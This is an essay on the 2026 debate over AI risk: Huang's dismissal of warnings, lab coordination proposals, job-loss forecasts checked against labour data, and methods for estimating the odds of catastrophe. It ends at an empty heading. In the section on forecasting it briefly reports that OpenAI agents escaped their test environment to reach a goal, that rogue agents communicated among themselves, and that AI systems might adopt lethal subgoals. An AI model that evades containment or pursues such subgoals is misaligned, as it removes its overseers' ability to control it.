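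They could escape by making an agreement, but only if each could check that the other was keeping it. Amodei's September plan therefore begins with verification. Every frontier lab would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, ongoing access much like an employee's, so they could report incidents and check that the lab kept its promises. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, without waiting for the other labs. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevents this. The last step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

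Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, thinks competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He thinks engineers could build the tools for restraint, but that political will is missing, as is legal protection for companies that might face antitrust claims if they held back together. He doubts that political will can develop while outsiders can't see what the labs are doing, since a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. So he wants people to demand that the labs disclose how fast capabilities are growing, report accidents and near misses, meet minimum standards in their safety plans, and allow independent assessment.

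Huang suspects that such proposals are requests for relief from existing law, and he told CBS that the AI leaders are "not asking for more laws", Hong reported. He is right about antitrust law, where both Amodei and Benton want room for companies to cooperate. Their other proposals would add to the labs' obligations. Amodei asked governments to force other frontier companies to admit evaluators, as Anthropic had promised to do. Benton's list is almost entirely new duties, and it overlaps with Huang's own call for independent safety auditors.

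The argument from competition supports putting pressure on the labs, but it doesn't settle what should create that pressure. A published record of near misses might work as well as an estimate of the odds of extinction, and Huang would have less to object to. Benton mostly asks for facts of that kind, although he also warns that humanity may not survive.

### Where the warners disagree

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio called on researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. Bengio (2026) addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He wrote that for years he had told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find a fix in time, because he needed to believe it to go on doing the work he loved, until ChatGPT changed his mind. He now thinks that safety work inside the companies doesn't slow the race enough, and that it sometimes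 conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

Bengio criticized the chief executives who share his fears. Altman and Amodei had given speeches very similar to his at the UN Security Council in September, and Altman had told the Council that "we have a choice in front of us". Bengio answered that the heads of the big labs don't act as if they believe they have a choice. He also rejected the two usual excuses, that China would build the technology first and that each company is the only one that would use it morally. Amodei relies on versions of both, arguing that authoritarian powers might control AI if careful companies didn't build it, and that Anthropic can set an example by being both safe and commercially successful.

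Bengio concedes that staff inside a lab have far more information and resources than outsiders. Benton described another reason people give for staying, which is that less conscientious people would replace them. Coxon described a less admirable attitude in a remark to *Time* that Bengio quoted. He spoke of an atmosphere "of almost resignation", in which people assume the race will happen anyway and try to make their own part of it safe. Of the three Anthropic researchers, Coxon left the industry, Benton went to an organization that checks the labs, and Hubinger backed Coxon's warning while defending the company's efforts. Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, and told his readers that it lacked time "and people like you".

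They also disagree about how frightening a warning should be. Amodei, whom Huang considers an alarmist, told people in *The Adolescence of Technology* to avoid "doomerism", which includes the belief that doom is inevitable. He calls that belief false and self-fulfilling. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objected that Amodei was casting himself as the reasonable man between two extremes and attacking anyone who spoke too plainly.

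They also disagree on how much risk would be tolerable. Bengio wrote that no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable, and presented this as common ground with Altman and Amodei. Taken literally, that would rule out building any AI system with even a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe. Amodei's plan is much less strict. He says that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress, and that progress "will still seem fast". Benton would count it as a win just to keep AI from improving faster than it does now.

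Amodei is in some ways closer to Huang than to Bengio. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and he wants to preserve America's lead and keep building AI. But he rejects Huang's claims that existing law is enough, that a lab can simply choose to slow down alone, and that talk of catastrophe does more harm than good.

### Neither doom nor abundance

Some critics think this whole argument starts from an exaggerated idea of AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They object that utopian and dystopian forecasts both treat AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. In *A guide to understanding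 AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) developed this into a programme for STABL, their new nonprofit research organization. They charted opinions about AI on two axes. One is how seriously people take AI's power to transform society. The other is how seriously they take bottlenecks, meaning the slow changes in organizations, professions and laws that have to happen before a new ability has much effect.

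Kapoor and colleagues want to take both AI's power and the bottlenecks seriously. They call people who believe in the power but ignore the bottlenecks technological determinists. They include many AI chief executives in this group, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who expect superintelligence to sweep everything aside and so concentrate on slowing it down. The opposite group treats existing institutions as fixed and wants to limit AI to fit them.

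Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. A determinist says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. A sceptic replies that drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which take years, and often stops there. Kapoor and colleagues accept the sceptic's point, then ask whether regulators and researchers could make the trials faster. Slow trials give some reason to doubt Amodei's timeline of five to ten years for most major diseases, but Kapoor and colleagues treat them as a problem that people can work on.

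Narayanan disagrees with Amodei most sharply over self-improvement. In September Anthropic published a chart of how far AI had automated its own research and engineering, and some readers took it as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. Narayanan replied that these readers were confusing several things. People can hand a task to an AI and still be involved in it. Automating every task doesn't automate the process that connects them, an automated process needn't produce faster progress, and faster progress needn't compound into an explosion. Each step needs its own evidence, and the highest level of automation on Anthropic's chart was at zero.

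Narayanan's main precedent is software. A year earlier, many people had expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, companies would produce vastly more software and programmers would become obsolete. Many companies then reached roughly that point, but they shipped software only moderately faster and still needed programmers, and the benefit to users remained unclear. He expects AI research to go the same way, with people still doing the work that falls between tasks and that nobody can specify well enough to hand over to AI.

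This conflicts with Amodei's claim that the acceleration has already started. Amodei can see inside a frontier lab and Narayanan can't, but Narayanan is right that more code and more experiments are not the same as more progress. Kapoor and colleagues tried to test this by having AI agents carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. The result applies to one generation of agents, and the researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models. Narayanan did not rely on the result in his argument because developers might soon overcome the agents' limits.

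Huang would like much of this. Narayanan's account of the work left to people resembles Huang's distinction between a task and a job. Kapoor and colleagues criticize resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, much as Huang complains that fear keeps people from useful technology. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on restricting those models.

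But they don't support his "0% chance" or his wish for no new AI laws. Huang regards self-improvement as something computing has always done. Narayanan agrees that people shouldn't mistake today's automation for an explosion, but he thinks humans could lose control in a fully closed loop, where AI improves AI without human involvement. He considers that loop a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a model uses. Kapoor and colleagues also think that making models safe is only one defence among several. They want societies to become resilient enough to withstand the harm when a model misbehaves or somebody misuses it. Huang's programme of sandboxes and verification mostly leaves out this resilience.

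Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the direction in which AI is heading from claims about speed and scale. Someone can accept that AI will take over more of AI research and still doubt that it will do so within a few years or transform the world shortly afterwards. But Williams thinks it would be wrong for sceptics to dismiss the believers as charlatans, because many are well informed and some have impressive forecasting records. Huang comes close to dismissing them in this way when he talks of ulterior motives.

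### Warnings as advertising

A company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) criticized tech "prophets" who present a godlike superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can protect humanity from it. On this reading, the warning helps the company convince customers and investors that the technology will be immensely capable, and convince governments to leave it with the people who understand the danger.

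Huang had said something very similar about Amodei in Paris, and he made the same charge in September in a remark about the cybersecurity industry. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, as Bomey reported.

The theory fits some warnings better than others. It doesn't explain why Coxon gave up his shares, or why Bengio, who tells researchers to leave the labs, would want to advertise for them. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan to align a superintelligence would be an odd way to promote the company. A defender of the theory could say that even a sincere warning can raise the value of the company it is about. That may be so, but it concerns the warning's effects and gives no reason to think the warning false.

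Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine but still criticizes his plan. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning that race and asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself. He concludes that people should take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power. Karpf's objection to self-policing also applies to Huang, who would leave most safety decisions to the labs, under the threat of being sued.

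In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) also treated the motives behind the warnings as separate from the danger. They allowed that Amodei, Altman and Musk might be backing a slowdown for selfish reasons, but still thought that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. They shared Huang's suspicion of the people giving the warnings, but did not see it as a reason to be reassured.

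In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) argues that panic about rogue synthetic minds and utopian promises about AI both depend on the same broken metaphors, which mislead the public about what computer systems do and push lawmakers off course. Huang made a similar point when he objected to calling software "relentless". But Sinha was writing about President Trump's campaign to rename AI "super intelligence", and Huang was leading the push for the new name, according to the Axios reporting that Stan cites. At a White House panel the day after Sinha's article appeared, Huang used the term repeatedly. When he once said "AI" by mistake, he corrected himself and said, "I am going to get good at this."

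## Have the forecasts of mass job loss failed?

Most of the predictions Huang lists as failures are about work. Whether they failed depends on what each person predicted and by when, and Huang's versions often differ from the originals.

### The forecasts and their deadlines

In May 2025, Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That period runs to May 2030, and less than a third of it had passed by December 2026.

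Amodei said "could" and gave no probability, so if unemployment never goes above 5%, he can say that he was describing a risk. The part of his forecast about entry-level jobs is also hard to check, and much harder than the part about unemployment, because official statistics sort jobs by occupation and not by seniority.

The two halves of Amodei's forecast don't fit together very well. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks not jobs* that Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, expects AI to displace about 15 million Americans over the next decade, or 9% of the workforce. Those figures imply a workforce of about 167 million. With unemployment near 4%, it would take about 10 million more unemployed people to reach 10%, and nearly 27 million to reach 20%. If all of them came from the lost half of entry-level white-collar jobs, there would have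 to be between 20 and 53 million such jobs to begin with. The higher figure is about a third of all American employment. So Amodei's worst case would require losses well beyond junior office work, while a milder version could come true without unemployment coming near 10%.

The loss Huang dismissed in July, half of all American jobs, would be far larger than any Amodei forecast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) counted 155.5 million wage and salary jobs in May 2025. Half of that is about 78 million, nearly three times the rise in unemployment in Amodei's worst case.

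In September, Huang gave the entry-level forecast a much shorter deadline of six to nine months, which may have come from a different forecast. Fortune (2026) gave the same deadline for Amodei's prediction about computer code, but that was also wrong, because Amodei had said three to six months.

Amodei has also changed his position, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*. In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. In June he argued that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Because he has taken all three positions, he will be partly right whatever happens to jobs.

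Amodei's forecast about code had a closer deadline. On 10 March 2025, he said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, so by September 2025 at the latest, and that in twelve months it "may be" writing essentially all of it (transcript in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He didn't specify whose code he meant.

*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, checked the forecast seven months later, reading it charitably as a claim about Anthropic alone. Redwood estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines that the company's engineers merged into shared code, and that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. Amodei had said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but when his interviewer asked again, he said it was true "on many teams".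 Redwood objected to these statements more than to the missed forecast, because Amodei had an incentive to make AI progress look fast and never clearly corrected the record.

VibecodedThis reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes Over 80% of Its Own Production Code* that Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code by May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Other companies were far behind. In a DX survey from early 2026, developers at more than 500 organizations estimated that AI had written an average of about 30% of their merged code.

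Huang is right that this forecast missed its date, and by a lot for the industry as a whole. But at Amodei's own company the share rose from a few per cent to over 80% in fifteen months, so the missed date is weak evidence that he exaggerates what AI can do. He also did not say that programmers would lose their jobs by that date. In the same answer, he said that people would still have to decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure, and that AI would make programmers more productive as long as such work remained. He expected AI to take over "all those little islands" of human work eventually.

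Hinton's forecast about radiologists is the oldest and did worst. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he advised that people stop training radiologists, saying it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, adds that he allowed ten years at most. So his deadline was 2021, or 2026 at the latest.

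Hinton later told Lohr (2025), in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Even so, his five-year forecast failed. Charles Kahn, a professor of radiology at the University of Pennsylvania, told Lohr that most AI tools for radiology still looked for one thing, such as a lung lesion, whereas a radiologist has to notice whatever is there.

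Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists was worse than his forecast. American radiologists often spend five or six years in specialist training, so anyone who followed the advice stayed out of a profession that was short of staff by the time they would have qualified. In May 2026 the recruiting platform RadBoard.io counted 7,469 open radiology posts, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. The average salary had reached $571,000.

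### How automation can add jobs

Automating a task can add jobs, as Huang thinks it has for radiologists, but only if demand grows by enough.

Suppose a hospital department handles 100 cases a week and each takes ten hours of work, for a total of 1,000 hours. If AI cuts the work per case by 40%, to six hours, the same 100 cases need only 600 hours. To keep everyone employed, the department needs 167 cases a week, an increase of 67%. To employ 20% more people, it needs 1,200 hours of work, or 200 cases, twice as many as before.

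In general, if AI removes a share *s* of the work per case and the number of cases grows by a share *g*, then

new employment ÷ old employment = (1 − *s*) × (1 + *g*),

and employment stays level when *g* = *s* ÷ (1 − *s*). The growth required rises steeply as AI gets better. A 10% saving needs 11% more cases, and a 90% saving needs ten times as many. Amodei's hopeful picture from May, in which AI does 90% of the job, therefore keeps everyone in work only if customers want ten times as much of what they produce.

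Whether they will depends a lot on price. Elasticity measures how strongly demand responds to price. In the simplest case, labour is the only cost and competition forces employers to pass on the whole saving, so the price also falls by 40%. With an elasticity of 1, customers spend the same total as before, buying 67% more cases, and employment doesn't change. A lower elasticity means fewer jobs, and a 20% rise in employment requires an elasticity of about 1.36. If labour makes up only half of the price, the same saving cuts the price by just 20%, and keeping employment level requires an elasticity of about 2.3. If employers keep the saving as profit, customers have no reason to buy more.

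Huang puts more weight on unmet demand than on price. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that at an event in San Francisco in late July, Huang spoke of a backlog of patients waiting for scans and a "backlog of ideas" waiting for programmers. The programmers are the better example, because a software company can always think of another product, though it still has to find buyers. Once a hospital clears its backlog, it needs staff only for new patients.

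Huang had stated the weak point of his argument a year earlier. He told Axios in 2025 that if people had "no new ideas", higher productivity would mean fewer workers and Amodei would be "absolutely correct". Huang appealed to history, in which people have always found more to do. That history is good evidence about machines that left most tasks to people, but weaker evidence about a technology that might also do the new tasks. If AI handles the extra cases from start to finish, demand can grow tenfold without employers hiring anyone.

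So far AI hasn't reached that point. Lichtenberg reported that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found no occupation in the US Labor Department's catalogue in which Claude handles every task. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks most jobs are reasonably safe in the medium run for this reason. He makes an exception for the "extreme scenario" of artificial general intelligence, which is what Amodei is worried about.

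Radiology fits the arithmetic, though it doesn't prove much about other jobs. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, enough to offset a saving of up to 20% in the work per case. Jeff Chang, a former radiologist who cofounded a company that sells AI tools to radiologists, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that its software saves close to an hour a shift, or about 10% of a ten-hour shift. So at least with tools like Chang's, demand grew by more than enough to offset the modest saving.

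AI made some scans cheaper and faster, but demand also grew because Americans got older and more of them had health insurance. Payment rules also protect radiologists, since Medicare and Medicaid pay for a reading only if a licensed physician makes the final interpretation. None of this would help a junior analyst whose employer is free to use software instead.

### Huang's own figures

According to The Next Web, Huang told Axios in July that the number of radiologists had risen by about 20%, paralegals by about 10% and manufacturing jobs by about 50%. The report gives no period or country for the first two figures and only "recent years" for the third. Huang was talking about American jobs, so American statistics are the natural ones to check his figures against.

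Counts of radiologists differ in whom they include. Imaging Technology News (2024) reported a study of radiologists enrolled to treat Medicare patients. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* covers all practising radiologists. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts only employees, not the self-employed; Radiology Business gives the Bureau's figure for 2022. For paralegals, the Bureau's 2025 count can be compared with its *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2022*.

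| US group | Period | Count | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists enrolled in Medicare | 2014 to 2023 | 30,723 to 36,024 | +17.3% |
| Practising radiologists | 2010 to 2022 | 34,328 to 38,306 | +12% |
| Employed radiologists | May 2022 to May 2023 | 29,250 to 31,960 | +9% |
| Employed paralegals and legal assistants | May 2022 to May 2025 | 345,240 to 392,880 | +14% |

Huang's figure of 20% growth in the number of radiologists is about right if he meant roughly the last ten years. At the growth rate in the Medicare count, that much growth takes a little over ten years. Over a shorter period, the figure looks too high. The 9% jump in a single year is mostly noise, because the 2023 estimate alone has a standard error of about 1,660 people. Much of the long-run growth also only kept up with the population. Between 2010 and 2022, the number of radiologists per 100,000 people rose only from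 11.1 to 11.5.

If anything, Huang understated his case on paralegals. Their number rose by 14% over three years, starting around the release of ChatGPT. AI is good at searching and drafting documents, so this growth is evidence against a sudden collapse. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* projects a gain of only 600 jobs between 2024 and 2034, on a base of 376,200. It projects 3% growth for all occupations and gives AI as a reason why demand for paralegals may lag.

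The manufacturing figure is wrong for the country as a whole. Axios' *Nvidia CEO* (2026) reported that American manufacturing employment was still below its post-pandemic peak, which rules out a 50% rise in recent years. Huang may have been thinking of a branch that supplies data centres, but that would be a small part of manufacturing. The people who build data centres work in construction, often on temporary jobs.

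### The labour market in 2026

HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) that US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. Hiring had stalled, and the loss of 6,000 jobs is negligible in a workforce of this size. Eighteen months after Amodei's forecast, unemployment was far below 10% and slightly lower than the 4.2% of the previous June.

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, and the total is little more than one job in a thousand. Goldman also estimated that construction jobs tied to data centres were 319,000 above trend.

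The two numbers measure different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show a net gain in jobs. The first is the total number of layoffs over three and a half years, and some of those people have found other work. The second is the number of extra construction jobs at one moment, and many of those will end when the buildings are finished. A laid-off graphic designer is also unlikely to become an electrician in Texas.

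The layoff count has errors in both directions. A company may blame AI for cuts it wanted to make anyway, and Axios reports that some analysts think firms citing AI are mostly moving money elsewhere. But a company that stops hiring never enters the count. Goldman tried to allow for this earlier in 2026 by looking at net employment. It estimated that AI was helping to remove 11,000 jobs a month in the most affected industries, such as marketing, graphic design and customer service, down from its previous estimate of 16,000.

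Even 11,000 a month is far below what Briggs, Goldman's own economist, expects. Fifteen million displaced workers over ten years would average 125,000 a month. Displaced workers can find new jobs, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but Briggs evidently thinks most of the disruption is still to come.

McCrory's July 2026 essay is the most direct test of whether AI has raised unemployment. He grouped workers by how many of their jobs' tasks people use Claude to automate, then used official data to compare unemployment in the more and less exposed groups. The more exposed group had not fared worse, as it should have if AI were putting people out of work. McCrory wrote that he saw no significant effect on the American labour market, and that he didn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year.

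Anthropic has an interest in reassuring people about its product, but its chief executive made the forecast, so McCrory had no obvious reason to play down the damage to jobs to suit his boss. His result is strong evidence that mass replacement had not begun by mid-2026. The one weakness he found was that hiring of young workers in exposed occupations had slowed over the past year.

### Young workers

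*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), used monthly payroll records from ADP, a company that processes wages for millions of Americans, to track employment by age and occupation. It found that after late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 13% relative to the less exposed ones. More experienced workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. The drop in entry-level software jobs was nearly 20%, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude*.

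Causes other than AI could produce a similar pattern. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic began to cut back. Those companies employ many young people in jobs exposed to AI. The Stanford researchers partly addressed this by controlling for shocks that hit a whole firm, so a company that was simply shrinking would not create the gap by itself. But a company that responded to higher interest rates by cutting its junior programmers first still could. The timing also casts doubt on AI as the cause, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022 and few employers can have reorganized their work around it within months.

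McCrory's finding for 2026 makes the AI explanation somewhat more likely, since the weakness among young workers persisted for years after the 2022 shock. But AI can discourage hiring without doing anyone's work. Axios notes that employers may be holding back because of what they expect AI to be able to do. In that case, forecasts like Amodei's could be keeping some young people from getting a first job, which would support Huang's complaint about them.

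All this is compatible with 4.0% unemployment, because young workers in exposed occupations are a small group. If these occupations employed 10 million people, 500,000 of them aged 22 to 25, losing a fifth of the young workers' jobs would mean 100,000 fewer jobs. That would badly hurt people trying to start their careers, but it would be only 1% of employment in those occupations. Even if all 100,000 people were out of work, the national unemployment rate would rise by only 0.06 percentage points. Many would soon find other work, and a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now serves coffee counts as employed.

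Comparisons like McCrory's can miss these people too. Official surveys classify unemployed people by their last occupation, so those who have never had a job aren't assigned one. A graduate who can't get into accounting therefore isn't counted in the unemployment rate for accountants.

AI can also eliminate jobs without anyone being dismissed. Axios disclosed in 2025 that its managers had to explain why AI wouldn't be doing a job before they could fill it. If a manager fails to make the case, the company never advertises the job, existing staff stay, and Goldman's count includes no layoff.

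Huang's distinction between a job and its tasks is least reassuring for junior workers. A senior lawyer can hand document review to AI and still advise clients and run cases. For a first-year associate, document review may be most of the job, and it is also how associates learn enough to become senior lawyers. AI could therefore make experienced people more valuable while removing the work that trains their successors. A firm might not notice the problem for years, until it needed more experienced staff and had not trained them.

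The process that Amodei fears would also begin with weak junior hiring and steady unemployment. In Axios' account, employers first stop opening new posts, then stop replacing people who leave, and only later replace existing staff with AI. An ordinary hiring slump looks much the same at first, because it too usually affects young people first. When hiring picks up after an ordinary slump, employers should take on juniors again in the occupations exposed to AI as well as elsewhere. If AI is doing the juniors' work, junior hiring in those occupations will still lag, and experienced workers in them may begin to fare worse before Amodei's deadline in May 2030.

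## Can a forecast of catastrophe be scientific?

Official statistics will show by 2030 whether Amodei was right about unemployment. A forecast of extinction is harder to check, because there are no past cases to count and nobody would be left to confirm it if it came true. Huang concludes that people should stop making such forecasts, but he has made one himself by putting the chance of extinction at zero.

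### What the numbers refer to

Huang's estimate of zero covers only the years to 2030. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026) summarizes him as objecting to predictions that AI could destroy humanity "in a few years".

Hinton's estimate has stayed about the same, but the outcome it refers to has changed. In 2024 he told BBC radio that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity, possibly within 30 years, according to Madhyamam's *AI could pose an existential threat*. In April 2025, in an interview quoted in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he gave the same range for AI systems taking control away from people, without naming a date. That July he spoke of a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). When Klein put the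 estimate to Huang, Scribner described the outcome as societal collapse. By October 2026 the outcome was again the end of humanity, now "in the coming decades", according to Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026).

Some of the variation probably comes from reporters. But takeover, collapse and extinction are different events. AI could take control without killing everyone, and a society could collapse and recover. Extinction is the narrowest outcome, so it should get the lowest probability. It doesn't, so Hinton is probably using "10% to 20%" to mean that the danger is serious, without having estimated each outcome separately. He came close to saying so in the 2025 interview, when he called the figure a "wild guess" and said that experts could agree only on something above 1% and below 99%.

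The industry calls such a guess p(doom), the probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity as a whole. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization. Axios adds that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

Hinton replied to Huang in October that he wasn't predicting anything specific. If someone told you that a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, he said, you wouldn't get on. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks a danger matters only if it is more likely than not. But it doesn't answer Huang's complaint that nobody knows the odds, because the passenger in the example has learned them from someone who does.

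### Where a probability could come from

A probability can express how strongly someone expects an event, even when there are no past cases to count. An insurer can count house fires, but engineers have to estimate how likely a new rocket is to fail before it has ever flown. They combine what they know about the parts, test results, and judgement. Other people can't check that estimate from a single launch, but they can check forecasters over many forecasts, because about one in ten of the events that good forecasters give a 10% chance should happen.

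A forecast of AI catastrophe starts with a mechanism. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) describes the one that worries Hinton. People give an AI system a goal, and it works out smaller goals that would help achieve it, one of which might be getting rid of people. No one has to intend any harm. "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them," Hinton said.

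To get a number out of this, a forecaster has to break the story into steps and multiply. Suppose there is an 80% chance that within 20 years someone builds an AI system powerful enough to defeat human attempts to stop it. Suppose that such a system has a 50% chance of adopting a lethal subgoal, and that if it does, there is a 25% chance that nobody catches the problem in time. Then

0.80 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.10,

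which is Hinton's lower figure. Somebody who prefers 50%, 20% and 5% gets 0.5%, a twentieth as much. All six inputs are invented, and that is the trouble with the method. It is useful for finding the step on which two people disagree, but moderate disagreements about each step multiply into an enormous one about the total.

Partial failures can establish some of the steps in a forecast of catastrophe. Airlines investigate near misses because crashes are too rare to learn enough from. Similarly, when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, people learned that agents will sometimes get past containment to reach a goal. In the interview that Constantin described, Hinton said that rogue agents communicating among themselves seemed like fiction not long ago, but now it has happened. Such events are better evidence than an argument because they could have turned out differently. But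 aviation has had enough crashes for investigators to estimate how often a near miss becomes one, while AI researchers have no comparable estimate of how often partial failures lead to catastrophe.

Another approach is to ask experts. AI Impacts, a group that has polled AI researchers several times since 2016, asked them how likely they thought extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity was. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that half of the respondents gave it 5% or more, and objected that the question's framing inflated the danger. AI Impacts replied in its *FAQ* that everyone who completed the survey had answered two such questions, drawn from four wordings. In 2023 the median was 5% on three of the wordings and 10% on the fourth.

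That rules out one badly worded question as the cause of the result, but it doesn't show that AI researchers are good at this kind of forecasting. Building neural networks gives people practice at judging what the next model will do, but very little at judging how governments, armies and companies would respond to it.

The word "catastrophe" also means very different things in different surveys. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds, with 272 experts in late 2025. The experts thought that 18 of the 24 risks they considered each had more than a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody changed course. A catastrophic outcome could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which a single bad hurricane can cause. This 10% is therefore not comparable to Hinton's, which refers to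 human extinction.

The Delphi answers are also hard to combine. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The risks overlap, so the experts' answers don't necessarily imply a figure that high. But people may give roughly 10% to any serious danger they are asked about.

### The newest panel

Forecasting panels try to deal with this by including superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on questions that resolve fairly soon. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity in which the Forecasting Research Institute included both superforecasters and experts. The superforecasters gave much lower estimates than the experts, a gap that the institute's research director discussed in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and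 experts think about existential risks*.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the ninth wave, from May and June 2026. The panel estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive, over 800 million, within a five-year period. It gave estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is still just a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

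| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These experts are much less worried than Hinton. Even if AI progresses rapidly, they see a 5% chance by 2050 of a catastrophe that most of humanity would survive. Huang could fairly round 0.08% by 2030 down to zero in a television interview, but he couldn't do that with 1%. His answer therefore depends on AI progressing slowly, which is an odd assumption for the head of a company that sells AI chips.

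The median expert also attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid world, and about 30% in the slow one. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting. The experts saw a 62% chance, and the superforecasters a 70% chance, of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage.

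LEAP began only in 2025, so its record is short, but forecasters in the institute's earlier tournament underestimated how fast AI would progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters of 2022 had given that a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. LEAP's members may have the same tendency. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance to AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved in November 2026 with a proof made with AI. The experts had thought such a result more likely than not by 2040, but if the chance was the same in each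 of the 15 years, their forecast implies only about a 6% chance in the first.

These misses are a reason to give the rapid row of the table more weight but not to raise the numbers in that row, because someone can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still judge correctly how dangerous the improved AI would be.

Readers also need to know how likely the scenario in each row is, and the institute has had trouble with this. According to comments under *Introducing LEAP*, it had to revise its first report after a critic pointed out that asking how the scenarios would later be judged isn't the same as asking how probable they are. For example, someone who thought the slow and rapid scenarios were equally likely, with nothing in between, would get an overall forecast of about 0.5% by 2030 and 6% by 2100.

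Some of the panel's other forecasts will be testable soon. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected $25 billion for 2026 if AI progresses slowly and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly, rising by 2031 to $46 billion in the slow scenario and $70 billion in the rapid one. If the panel does well on questions like these, people will have some reason to listen to it about rarer events, but only some, because being good at forecasting cybercrime losses may not make it good at forecasting whether civilization survives.

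### What four safe years would prove

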